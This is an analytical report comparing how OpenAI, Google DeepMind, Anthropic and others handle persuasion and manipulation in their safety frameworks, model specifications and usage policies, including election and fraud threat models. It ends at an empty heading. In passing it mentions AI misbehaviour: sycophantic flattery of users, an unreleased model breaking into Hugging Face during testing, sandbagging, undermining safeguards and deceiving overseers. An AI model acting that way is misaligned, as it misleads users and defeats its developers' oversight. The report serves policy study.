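# Persuasion in AI developers' policies as a dangerous capability and as a rule of conduct

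## Two kinds of rule about persuasive AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change what people believe and do by talking with them. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, address this in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework sets out the safeguards a company must have in place before it releases or further develops a model with particular dangerous capabilities. A model specification describes how the model should behave, including how it may and may not influence the people it talks to. Companies also publish usage policies, which bind their customers.

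### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, by fair means or unfair. A woman persuades her brother not to buy a car he wants by showing him its repair bills, which he can check. Manipulation is narrower, covering only influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. A dealer manipulates the brother by inventing a second buyer, due within the hour, so that he signs before he has time to think about the price or check the dealer's story.

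A rule against all persuasion would prohibit many uses that nobody wants to stop. Fortune (2025) cited researchers at Cornell University and MIT who found that conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. Presumably a chatbot could use the same skill to persuade people to believe one. A test that records only how much opinions changed therefore cannot distinguish help from harm. The tester also has to examine how the model changed those opinions and what it led people to believe. Developers define manipulation differently, so two policies that mention it may not cover the same conduct.

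### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to elicit the behaviour, while its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use or under a given instruction. Suppose testers stop a model from refusing harmful requests, tell it to talk a lonely pensioner into changing a will, and find that it does this skilfully in simulated chats. If the released version never tries this with its users, the model has the capability without the propensity.

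A weaker model might tell nearly every user that their business plan is brilliant. The flattery would be clumsy and most people would discount it, so the model would do badly on a test of persuasive power. But it would flatter users constantly, and a few would put their savings into their plans. This tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests is usually called sycophancy.

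Capability and propensity need different tests, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other. For capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing with the strongest available settings, the best supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI wants to know what a determined attacker could get from the model, and it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on that. A propensity test keeps the training and safeguards the model will have when people use it, and records what the model does.

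Which property matters depends on where the bad intention comes from. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that a person sets out to do harm with the model. Its listed factors for deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable are the strength of the company's safeguards, the scale of the release, what rival models can already do, and past incidents. The framework lists model propensities as a factor for AI systems that speed up AI research, but not for misuse. Neither list is exhaustive, but the difference makes sense if a human attacker supplies the motive. It fits the flattering model poorly because nobody intends harm in that case.

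### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the three earliest detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The paper shows that all three share a basic structure. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must take certain precautions before it goes further. Sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish similar frameworks.

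The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework shows the steps:

1. **Name the capability.** OpenAI lists three Tracked Categories, which are capabilities that it measures for each covered release: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
2. **Set a threshold.** Each category has a High level, at which a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical level, at which it opens a new one.
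3. **Test.** Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can ask for deeper work such as trials by outside experts.
4. **Require safeguards.** At High, safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases the model. At Critical, they must do so during development as well. The panel makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

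In 2026 OpenAI applied the rule at its highest level, Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity. The company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the finding, placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, and required stronger safeguards.

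An if-then rule depends on someone noticing that its condition has been met, and this weakness became apparent in the same weeks. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

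A developer takes none of these steps for a capability that is not on the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, of December 2023, tracked persuasion. As METR quoted the rule, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, so a "high" score for persuasion would have blocked a release. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it concluded that the risks did not fit its criteria, and a persuasion score can no longer block a release under the framework. OpenAI also did not make persuasion a Research Category, its label for capabilities that it studies but does not yet track.

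Google DeepMind's framework has the same design under other names. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses "early warning evaluations" to gauge how close a model is to one. If a model reaches such a level, an internal governance body must review a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the review of a safety case as a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

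Google DeepMind's framework sets a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation and labels it exploratory. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels to catch harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons of mass destruction and the risk that a model escapes human control, but not manipulation, so a model that could do significant but not severe harm through manipulation crosses no threshold in the framework.

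At both companies, the developer's own staff judge the test results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, credits the company with improvements but finds the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

### How a model specification works

A framework governs what the company does with a model, while a model specification governs what the model does in conversation. OpenAI's specification is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's Constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how such a document works in practice.

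Staff write down the behaviour they want, often with short examples of an answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it. They then train models to behave that way and test whether the models do. The text is partly a target, and OpenAI usually writes it for a point between the present and three months ahead. Outsiders can also use the text to tell whether a behaviour they dislike is intended or a fault.

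Because instructions from different parties can conflict, the Model Spec ranks them in an order OpenAI calls the chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the instructions of operators (the businesses and programmers who build products on the model, whom OpenAI calls developers) and then those of users. Every rule in the Spec also has a level of authority. Hard rules hold whatever an operator or user asks for, so the model should refuse a request for help with a bomb. Defaults hold unless someone with enough authority changes them. For example, the Spec contains a default against abuse, but a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one.

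That ranking matters a great deal for persuasion. A shop that builds a sales assistant on the model may be able to switch off a rule against manipulating users if the rule is a default, but not if it is a hard rule.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may not yet reflect a new rule, or may accidentally produce behaviour that contradicts the Spec. Real use also includes situations that training did not cover. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in a new situation. To find where its models fall short, OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples.

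When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec until the two agree. This is a repair procedure, not a release gate (a check that can stop or delay a model's release), and it lets the company resolve a conflict by relaxing the rule.

### What a usage policy adds

A usage policy is a set of rules for people. OpenAI, for example, prohibits using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. Its 2025 framework lists this ban and investigations of misuse among the measures that now deal with persuasion. Those investigations include the search for influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion.

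Enforcement happens mostly after a model is released. Anthropic regularly updates its policy and detection methods in response to how people use its models. These methods include classifiers, which are automated programs that flag suspect use. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Psychological Manipulation and Harmful Content*, a summary of part of Anthropic's policy, users who break the rules face throttled service, suspension or permanent loss of access.

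Bans can stop a propagandist when no framework threshold would, but only if the company detects the campaign. They don't help when a model manipulates or flatters a user unprompted, because no customer has broken a rule.

| | Frontier safety framework | Model specification | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What sets the rule off** | A model reaches the threshold for a listed capability | A conversation in which a rule about the model's behaviour applies | A person or company uses the model for a banned purpose |
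| **Who checks, and when** | The developer's testers and an internal review body, mostly before release | The developer's researchers, during training and in behaviour tests | The developer's monitoring staff and classifiers, mostly after release |
| **What follows from a breach** | No release until safeguards are sufficient; at OpenAI's Critical level, limits on development too | The developer retrains the model or revises the rule | Throttling, suspension or a ban |

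### The documents in order of date

Since late 2025 some developers have also published compliance documents, which look like safety frameworks but exist to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the Californian law and other regulatory requirements. Both companies also keep their voluntary frameworks, which list different risks from the compliance documents. Anthropic's compliance document includes harmful manipulation, while the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic summarised them in July 2026, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

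Developers that list persuasion as a risk do not always set a test for it. OpenAI names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but describes graded risk tiers only for its other three categories. It holds that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation better than model evaluations beforehand.

Someone reviewing these policies therefore needs to check whether any document requires someone to look for a given harm from persuasion and act on what they find. Searching for the word "persuasion" or "manipulation" is not enough. The answer depends on the company and the date.

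- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, with persuasion as a tracked category.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI's second version, dated 15 April, moves persuasion out of the framework and leaves it to the Model Spec, usage rules and misuse investigations.
- **September 2025:** On 22 September Flynn and colleagues announce a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind.
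- **December 2025:** Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December; the announcement does not mention manipulation, though the company's summary of July 2026 does.
- **April 2026:** Google DeepMind issues version 3.1 on 17 April, with lower capability levels for some risks but not for manipulation.
- **May 2026:** OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, and harmful manipulation returns to its documents as a compliance category.

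## How safety frameworks define dangerous persuasion

Dangerous persuasion is harder to define than dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a framework can refer to something definite, such as a working exploit or a usable laboratory protocol. A model that argues slightly better than the average person may be harmless, or it may help to swing an election if someone uses it on millions of voters. OpenAI wrote thresholds for persuasion into its voluntary framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did the same in September 2025. Their definitions differ in ways that affect what each company has to test.

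### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework covered catastrophic risks, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. It defined the persuasion category as the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, with model-generated content. The content could be static, like an article, or interactive, like a chat. The category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). The definition did not distinguish between fair and unfair means of persuasion.

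OpenAI based the levels on what grade of human persuasion a model could produce cheaply. Strong persuasion, such as a campaigner's one-to-one conversation with a voter or a highly polished podcast, is normally rare because it takes a lot of work. A model can produce persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost, so even average skill matters. OpenAI compared the Medium level to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

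| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reason for the threshold | What a score at this level blocked, with safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect | Nothing |
| **Medium** | As persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a talk with a random person | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams | Nothing |
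| **High** | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Release |
| **Critical** | Able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | Release and further development |

OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. Only the second score counted for release, so the company could lower a model from High to Medium, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by giving access only to trusted customers. The first score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. At Critical, the company also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin such persuasion without being told to.

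In one of the two worked examples in OpenAI's framework, a model's High score for persuasion delays its release. The testing team reports the score, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence. OpenAI holds the model back while staff add safeguards and protect it from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. Further tests then put the model at Medium, a qualified outside auditor confirms the result if OpenAI can find one, and the company releases the model.

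OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative. It also published a sample scorecard of tests it might run, with placeholders instead of results. In one proposed experiment, people would have long conversations with a digital "friend", and testers would see whether a model changed their political views more than a real person did. Others would test whether a model could get employees to enter their login details on a fake site or run code with a hidden backdoor. These actions could hurt the employees or their company, which is close to what the Critical level describes.

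### The ratings OpenAI gave its models

OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated persuasion Medium and every other category Low. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so GPT‑4o was classed as Medium risk.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as just reaching Medium for text and Low for voice. For text, it compared the model's articles and chats with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI had set the cut-offs between risk levels before the study, but the system card's account of the study does not include them.

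For its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI had the model reply to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored the persuasiveness of these replies and of human replies that had been persuasive. A randomly chosen reply from o1 had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI concluded that o1 did not outperform top human writers and rated it Medium. It would have treated a result above 95% as clearly superhuman. The *o3-mini System Card* reports a similar result and the same rating.

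Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, also received a Medium rating in early 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* notes that the tool writes impressive arguments but is slow, expensive to run and subject to usage limits. Someone planning a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper and faster model. This reasoning is sensible and fits OpenAI's original concern with cheap persuasion. But the four levels refer only to how persuasive the content is, so OpenAI was now considering speed, cost and usage limits, which its written thresholds left out.

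The persuasion tests OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5 no longer involved people. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* lists two tests, both games in which the model tries to influence GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the highest success rate of the models compared at getting GPT-4o to hand over money and to say a secret word. OpenAI again gave a Medium rating. It had defined its risk levels by a model's effect on people, and these games offer only indirect evidence of that effect.

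OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in the system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5. It wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how someone personalises the content, distributes it and presents it over time. The influence operations it had detected often used repeated exposure or emotional reliance.

All five models were rated Medium, the highest level at which OpenAI allowed a release, so none of these ratings blocked a launch. The ratings are weak evidence that the models were well short of High. None of the reported tests compared a model with anyone resembling a country-wide change agent, and a score just above the average op-ed could be far from that level or close to it. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, which ended the series of ratings. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under the revised framework,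 gives results for three Tracked Categories, none of which is persuasion.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its misuse risks, beside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. There is a single Critical Capability Level, called "harmful manipulation level 1". A model reaches it if all of these conditions hold:

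- The model's manipulative capabilities are strong enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
- It can do this in "identified high stakes contexts".
- The change happens over the course of people's interactions with the model.
- The likely result is additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind states that it has developed specific scenarios for each risk, so it may well have a list, but readers cannot tell whether it includes elections, medical decisions or personal finance. The framework also does not explain what makes a capability manipulative rather than merely persuasive. Both gaps matter to anyone checking a test result, because the company could choose contexts in which its model is bad at manipulating people.

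The last condition also means that an experiment alone cannot settle whether a model has reached the level. If testers found that a model changes how people invest their savings, Google DeepMind would still have to judge whether criminals could use this ability widely enough to cause severe harm. Careful reviewers who accept the experiment's result could still disagree about that.

Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory. It says research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage and warns that it may change the definition substantially. The safeguards are still required despite the label. Version 3.0 also had exploratory levels for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and Google DeepMind explicitly exempted those from its rules for accepting risk. It did not exempt manipulation, which remained under the ordinary rules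 for misuse.

Under those rules, the company sets an alert threshold below the level itself, to warn that a model may reach the level before the next assessment. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is and draw up a response plan. If it reaches the level itself, two kinds of safeguard apply:

- **Deployment safeguards** limit what users can do with the model. They may include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, checking users' identities and acting against their accounts. An internal body must approve the safety case before external release.
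- **Security safeguards** protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could remove the other safeguards. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation.

Google DeepMind gave two reasons for not asking for more security. The first was that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The second was that stronger security would slow innovation. The company can depart from the recommended level, for example if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker protection.

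A model at this level can remain in development without the deployment safeguards if the company considers its security adequate. OpenAI's beta framework was stricter at its highest level. If a model scored Critical for persuasion, further development had to stop until safeguards lowered the score. Google DeepMind has no higher level for manipulation.

### What version 3.1 changed

In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind kept its definition of the manipulation level and the warning that it is exploratory. The company raised the recommended security from level 2 to "2+" for manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that do not work for a state. Possible measures include background checks for staff with sensitive access and simulated attacks by skilled hackers. The company kept its old argument against costly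 security for manipulation, even though it now recommends a higher level.

The new Tracked Capability Levels, which require a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, do not cover manipulation, although Google DeepMind may add levels for other risks as its analysis develops. Version 3.1 also moved misalignment out of its exploratory section, which left harmful manipulation as the only level labeled exploratory.

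Google DeepMind's framework mainly addresses manipulation by outsiders who use a released model or steal one. Its deployment safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases, and the company currently considers its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, adequate for misuse by its own insiders. The framework therefore does little to address concerns about how a developer might use its own model.

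Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 of its framework and reported in November 2025 that the model had not reached the manipulation level. In studies with human participants, the model was more effective than a non-AI comparison but stayed below the alert threshold. These studies provide more direct evidence than a game between two models, but the result is still hard for an outsider to interpret because the framework does not give a figure for the alert threshold.

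### Frameworks without a persuasion threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for persuasion. In the October 2024 version, the company recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The thresholds in its July 2026 summary do not cover persuasion either.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind began from almost the same premise, that the science is immature, but Google DeepMind set an exploratory threshold for persuasion and Anthropic did not. An exploratory threshold obliges a company to run tests and gives outsiders something to ask about. However, a company may not be able to tell when a model has crossed a vague line, and a statement that the model is below it can sound more reassuring than it should. Anthropic avoided making a promise it might not know how to keep, but as a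 result no persuasion test result, however alarming, would trigger a safeguard under its voluntary policy.

The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 also left persuasion out:

- **Meta** covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.
- **Microsoft** covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.
- **Amazon** covered weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research.

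xAI, the developer of Grok, took another approach in its framework of August 2025. It set a limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This is a measure of propensity, and it has the advantage of a number that anyone can check. But half is a generous allowance, and dishonesty is a poor substitute for persuasive power. A model could pass while steering people with selective but true statements, and a clumsy liar that persuades nobody could fail.

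### The definitions compared

| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the persuading?** | A model, whoever is directing it | A model, whoever is directing it | A person who misuses a model |
| **Who is persuaded?** | A country's population, by implication | Almost anyone | People in high-stakes contexts that the framework does not list |
| **How large must the effect be?** | Comparable to that of a country-wide change agent | Large enough to make people act against their natural interest | Systematic and substantial changes in beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm likely to follow |
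| **Is there a number?** | No | No | No |

In the same beta document, OpenAI did give an example of a numerical threshold for cybersecurity, under which a model would count as Medium if it more than halved the time a skilled attacker needs for key tasks. It gave no similar figure for persuasion, such as the share of people who must change their minds or how long the change must last.

The difference in the first row affects which models a company must worry about. OpenAI's levels depend only on what a model's content can do, so they could apply to a model that manipulates people on its own initiative. Google DeepMind's level is part of a set of rules about people with harmful aims.

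OpenAI's High level is hard to apply because it uses a country-wide change agent as its benchmark, and such a person's influence doesn't come from words alone. A party leader or a famous preacher, for example, might also rely on a large following and years of trust. If testers showed strangers that person's speech without a name on it, they would measure only a small part of that influence. They could similarly underestimate a model's influence if they tested its writing without the network of accounts that might spread it.

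### Why "convince almost anyone" is hard to test

The Critical level requires evidence about nearly everybody. If "almost anyone" means at least 95 people in 100, the model would have to succeed with 59 people in a row to show this with the usual 95% statistical confidence, because a model with a true success rate of 95% would do this slightly less than one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If one person resisted, the testers would need 92 successes among 93 people. Tests of this size are manageable, but they would cover only one request and one kind of participant. People who volunteer for studies may be easier to persuade than an official who guards state secrets.

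The action must also go against the person's interest, which makes a realistic test unethical. Researchers cannot let a model persuade people to give up their savings. Even in the GPT-4o voice study, which measured shifts in hypothetical party preferences, OpenAI played participants audio clips for the opposing view afterwards to limit any lasting effect. Testers can have the model ask for something harmless instead, such as a small donation, but a model that can persuade someone to give away two dollars might not be able to persuade them to give away a house. Testers must also decide what a person's interest is, since a donor who gives enough to cause themselves hardship may be a victim or may simply be generous.

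Comparisons with human writers do not show whether a model has reached the Critical level, which depends on how many people would act. The raters in the o1 study judged how persuasive each reply was, but they were not the people whose minds the replies were meant to change. A model could beat the human reply every time and still convince few people if the human replies were weak or the opinions were firmly held.

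A low score is also hard to interpret, because someone who resists a ten-minute chat might give in after six months of daily conversation with a model that remembers their worries. OpenAI already treats its results as a lower bound, and for persuasion, more time with the target might also raise them.

These difficulties make it risky to wait for proof that a model has reached the top level. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the beta framework but found it very vague in places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, argues that a company needs to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems.

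A test like the fake login test in OpenAI's sample scorecard would be more practical. A company can run it on its own staff, with safeguards so that nobody loses anything, and count how many hand over their passwords. If a model fooled most of a group trained to expect such tricks, the company would have good reason to act well before the model reached the Critical level, even though the result would not show that the model can convince almost anyone. OpenAI would have had to decide in advance what success rate should count as High, and its framework did not set one.

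## Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, checked against its own criteria

In one paragraph of its revised framework of 15 April 2025, OpenAI explained why it had removed persuasion. It wrote that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also argued that many of the problems need systemic or societal solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops a standard for recording where digital content comes from, and to its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

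In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also promised to keep studying its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people.

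OpenAI did not publish a score for persuasion on each criterion, but the criteria are public, so anyone can try to work the scores out.

### The five criteria

OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all of these conditions:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable chain of causes from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
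3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model (an account of who does the harm and how) leads to severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021. An outcome also counts as new if the scale, the type of attacker or the cost would have been out of reach.
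5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

Persuasion would qualify for tracking if a single threat model met all five criteria, but not if one threat model were severe and only a different one were measurable.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. A footnote in the paragraph on persuasion cites the definition of severe harm, which suggests that it failed the severity criterion. Yet the 2023 beta framework set a similar bar for severity, and OpenAI tracked persuasion under it for more than a year. Zvi Mowshowitz looked for a technical explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found only the fifth criterion, which OpenAI had adapted from Meta's framework.

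Two threat models show how much the assessment depends on the details. In the first, a small group that wants its candidate to win a close national election uses a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters, and the candidate wins because of them. In the second, criminal gangs use a model to run scams on millions of people at once, from the first friendly message to the last payment.

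| | Election interference | Large-scale fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Passes, if a changed election result can lead to severe harm | Passes |
| **Measurable** | Passes in part | Passes for single conversations, less clearly for total losses |
| **Severe** | Has no score until someone converts it into deaths, injuries or dollars | Passes only if the losses from many gangs are added together |
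| **Net new** | Passes for a small group, doubtful for a rich state | Passes on cost, and on scale if losses go far beyond existing fraud |
| **Instantaneous or irremediable** | Depends on whether the next election counts as a remedy | Passes for each victim, doubtful for the total |

### Election interference

Suppose 50 million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by half a percentage point, or 250,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so just over 125,000 switches would reverse the result. If one conversation in a hundred produces a switch, that would take about 12.5 million conversations, enough to reach a quarter of the voters. The rate is an assumption, but the example shows that a model could change a close result without extraordinary powers of persuasion if it reached enough people.

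Testing for such a small effect is possible but expensive. An experiment could compare people who talked to the model with people who did not. If about half of the people in each arm would support the candidate anyway, then with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each arm needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000 people. Asking people for their views both before and after the conversation would reduce that number. Even a perfect experiment would not show whether the group could get millions of voters to talk to its chatbot.

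That gap does not necessarily mean persuasion fails the second criterion, because OpenAI accepts indirect measures elsewhere. To assess the risk of biological weapons, for example, OpenAI tests whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory processes, although a good result does not prove that the person could build and release a weapon. But experts can list the five stages of making a biological weapon, and OpenAI tests for information on all of them, whereas nobody has an equally settled list of stages for swinging an election.

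Severity is the hardest criterion to apply because it is measured in deaths, injuries and dollars, none of which directly measures a stolen election. To score one, someone has to assume what harm would follow, such as the winner starting a war that kills 5,000 people or ruining the country's trade at a cost of $300 billion. The score then depends on what the winner does in office, which no test of the model can predict. If the winner governed peacefully and competently, the score would be zero, even though the voters would still have lost their say over who governs them.

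OpenAI applied its criteria more flexibly to AI self-improvement, which it tracks. At the Critical level, it describes the risk as new capabilities emerging too fast for its oversight, including its ability to keep the AI system under human control. It doesn't measure this risk in deaths or dollars either, and it calls the consequences hard to predict. OpenAI could reasonably answer that self-improvement might speed up every other danger, including biological weapons, so the route to mass death is easier to see. But a group that gains control of a government through manipulation might also gain control of an army. If OpenAI accepts indirect routes to severe harm for self-improvement, it needs a reason to reject them for persuasion.

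The election case meets the novelty criterion fairly well. OpenAI's wording covers the type of attacker and the cost, so the outcome counts as new if a small group can achieve it. Governments and parties tried to sway elections long before 2021, and a rich state could already hire thousands of people to do it, but a dozen people with a small budget could not. At twenty conversations a day, human canvassers would need 625,000 working days to hold 12.5 million conversations.

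The last criterion includes the word "instantaneous", which OpenAI defines by what happens once the outcome has occurred. Persuasion therefore doesn't fail the test just because it usually works slowly. Preparing a biological attack can take months too. After election day, a court might annul the result if it had proof of an illegal campaign. A recount would not help because the voters did mark their ballots that way. They could remove the government at the next election, unless it had changed the rules by then or had already started the war. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a feasible remedy.

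### Large-scale fraud

The harm from fraud does have a unit, because victims lose money. The model also causes this harm in few steps, by gaining someone's trust, asking for money and getting it. Testers can measure something fairly close to the harmful act by counting how many volunteers send a small sum or reveal a password. They would still have to estimate how many victims a gang could reach and how much each would lose.

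Gangs would have to take $10,000 from each of 20 million people to reach $200 billion, roughly the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. One gang is unlikely to manage this. Many gangs using similar models over several years might, but in its definition of severe harm OpenAI does not specify whether to add up the damage from separate attackers, or over what period. It also does not specify whether stolen money counts as economic damage. Most readers would surely count it, although an economist might object that the thief gains what the victim loses.

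In 2021, gangs could already hire people to run scams, but wages limited how many victims they could talk to for weeks on end. A model that does this work cheaply would meet the fourth criterion on cost. It would also meet it on scale if total losses rose far above what human scammers already take.

The result on the fifth criterion also depends on whether fraud is counted per victim or as a total. Each victim loses the money immediately and may never get it back. But losses of $200 billion build up over months or years, and in that time banks can block payments, police can warn the public and OpenAI can close accounts. Fraud is severe only when counted as a total, and society has time to limit that total. This makes fraud different from an engineered virus that is already spreading.

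The cybersecurity category does not cover fraud by persuasion. Its thresholds concern hacking, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a model can talk a widower into transferring his savings without hacking anything. OpenAI treats fraud as a matter of how its models respond to requests. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles requests to help commit fraud more safely than an earlier model did. Safer responses help against criminals who use OpenAI's own service, but this result does not measure how well the model could deceive people if someone got past its refusals.

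OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion is defensible on a strict reading of its five criteria, because neither threat model clearly meets all of them. But the decision is close, and OpenAI has not published the assumptions behind it. A company that added up fraud losses worldwide and treated stolen money as unrecoverable could apply the same criteria and decide to track persuasion.

### Why persuasion is not a Research Category either

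A capability can fail the five criteria and still become a Research Category. OpenAI requires only that it could cause or contribute to severe harm and that the company is working now to prepare for future risks. Five capabilities received this status in April 2025:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** performing differently in tests than in real use, so that the tests mislead.
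- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself and gathering resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** working against the controls placed on the model.
- **Nuclear and radiological:** helping someone to make or obtain such a weapon.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion looks odd compared with its treatment of nuclear weapons. OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development because much of the necessary information is classified, but it kept the subject in the framework, partly because the harm could be so great. Persuasion is also difficult to measure, but researchers can study it with ordinary volunteers and without security clearance.

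Making persuasion a research category would have created some obligations. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for these categories, improving the tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies changing the framework. OpenAI has promised to continue studying persuasion, but that promise includes no such review, so there is no set process for bringing a worrying result to the people who decide on releases.

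Two other categories still cover parts of the old one. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where the model needs it, for example to get a password from an employee during a cyberattack. Undermining safeguards includes deception as one method, which covers a model that deceives the staff who oversee it. Both categories concern persuasion as a step in something else, and neither clearly applies to a model that deceives a million voters on a client's instructions.

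Even this partial coverage may not lead to much testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the revision, notes it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure capabilities in the Research Categories. The company's promise to publish evaluation results covers only Tracked Categories.

### The case for removal

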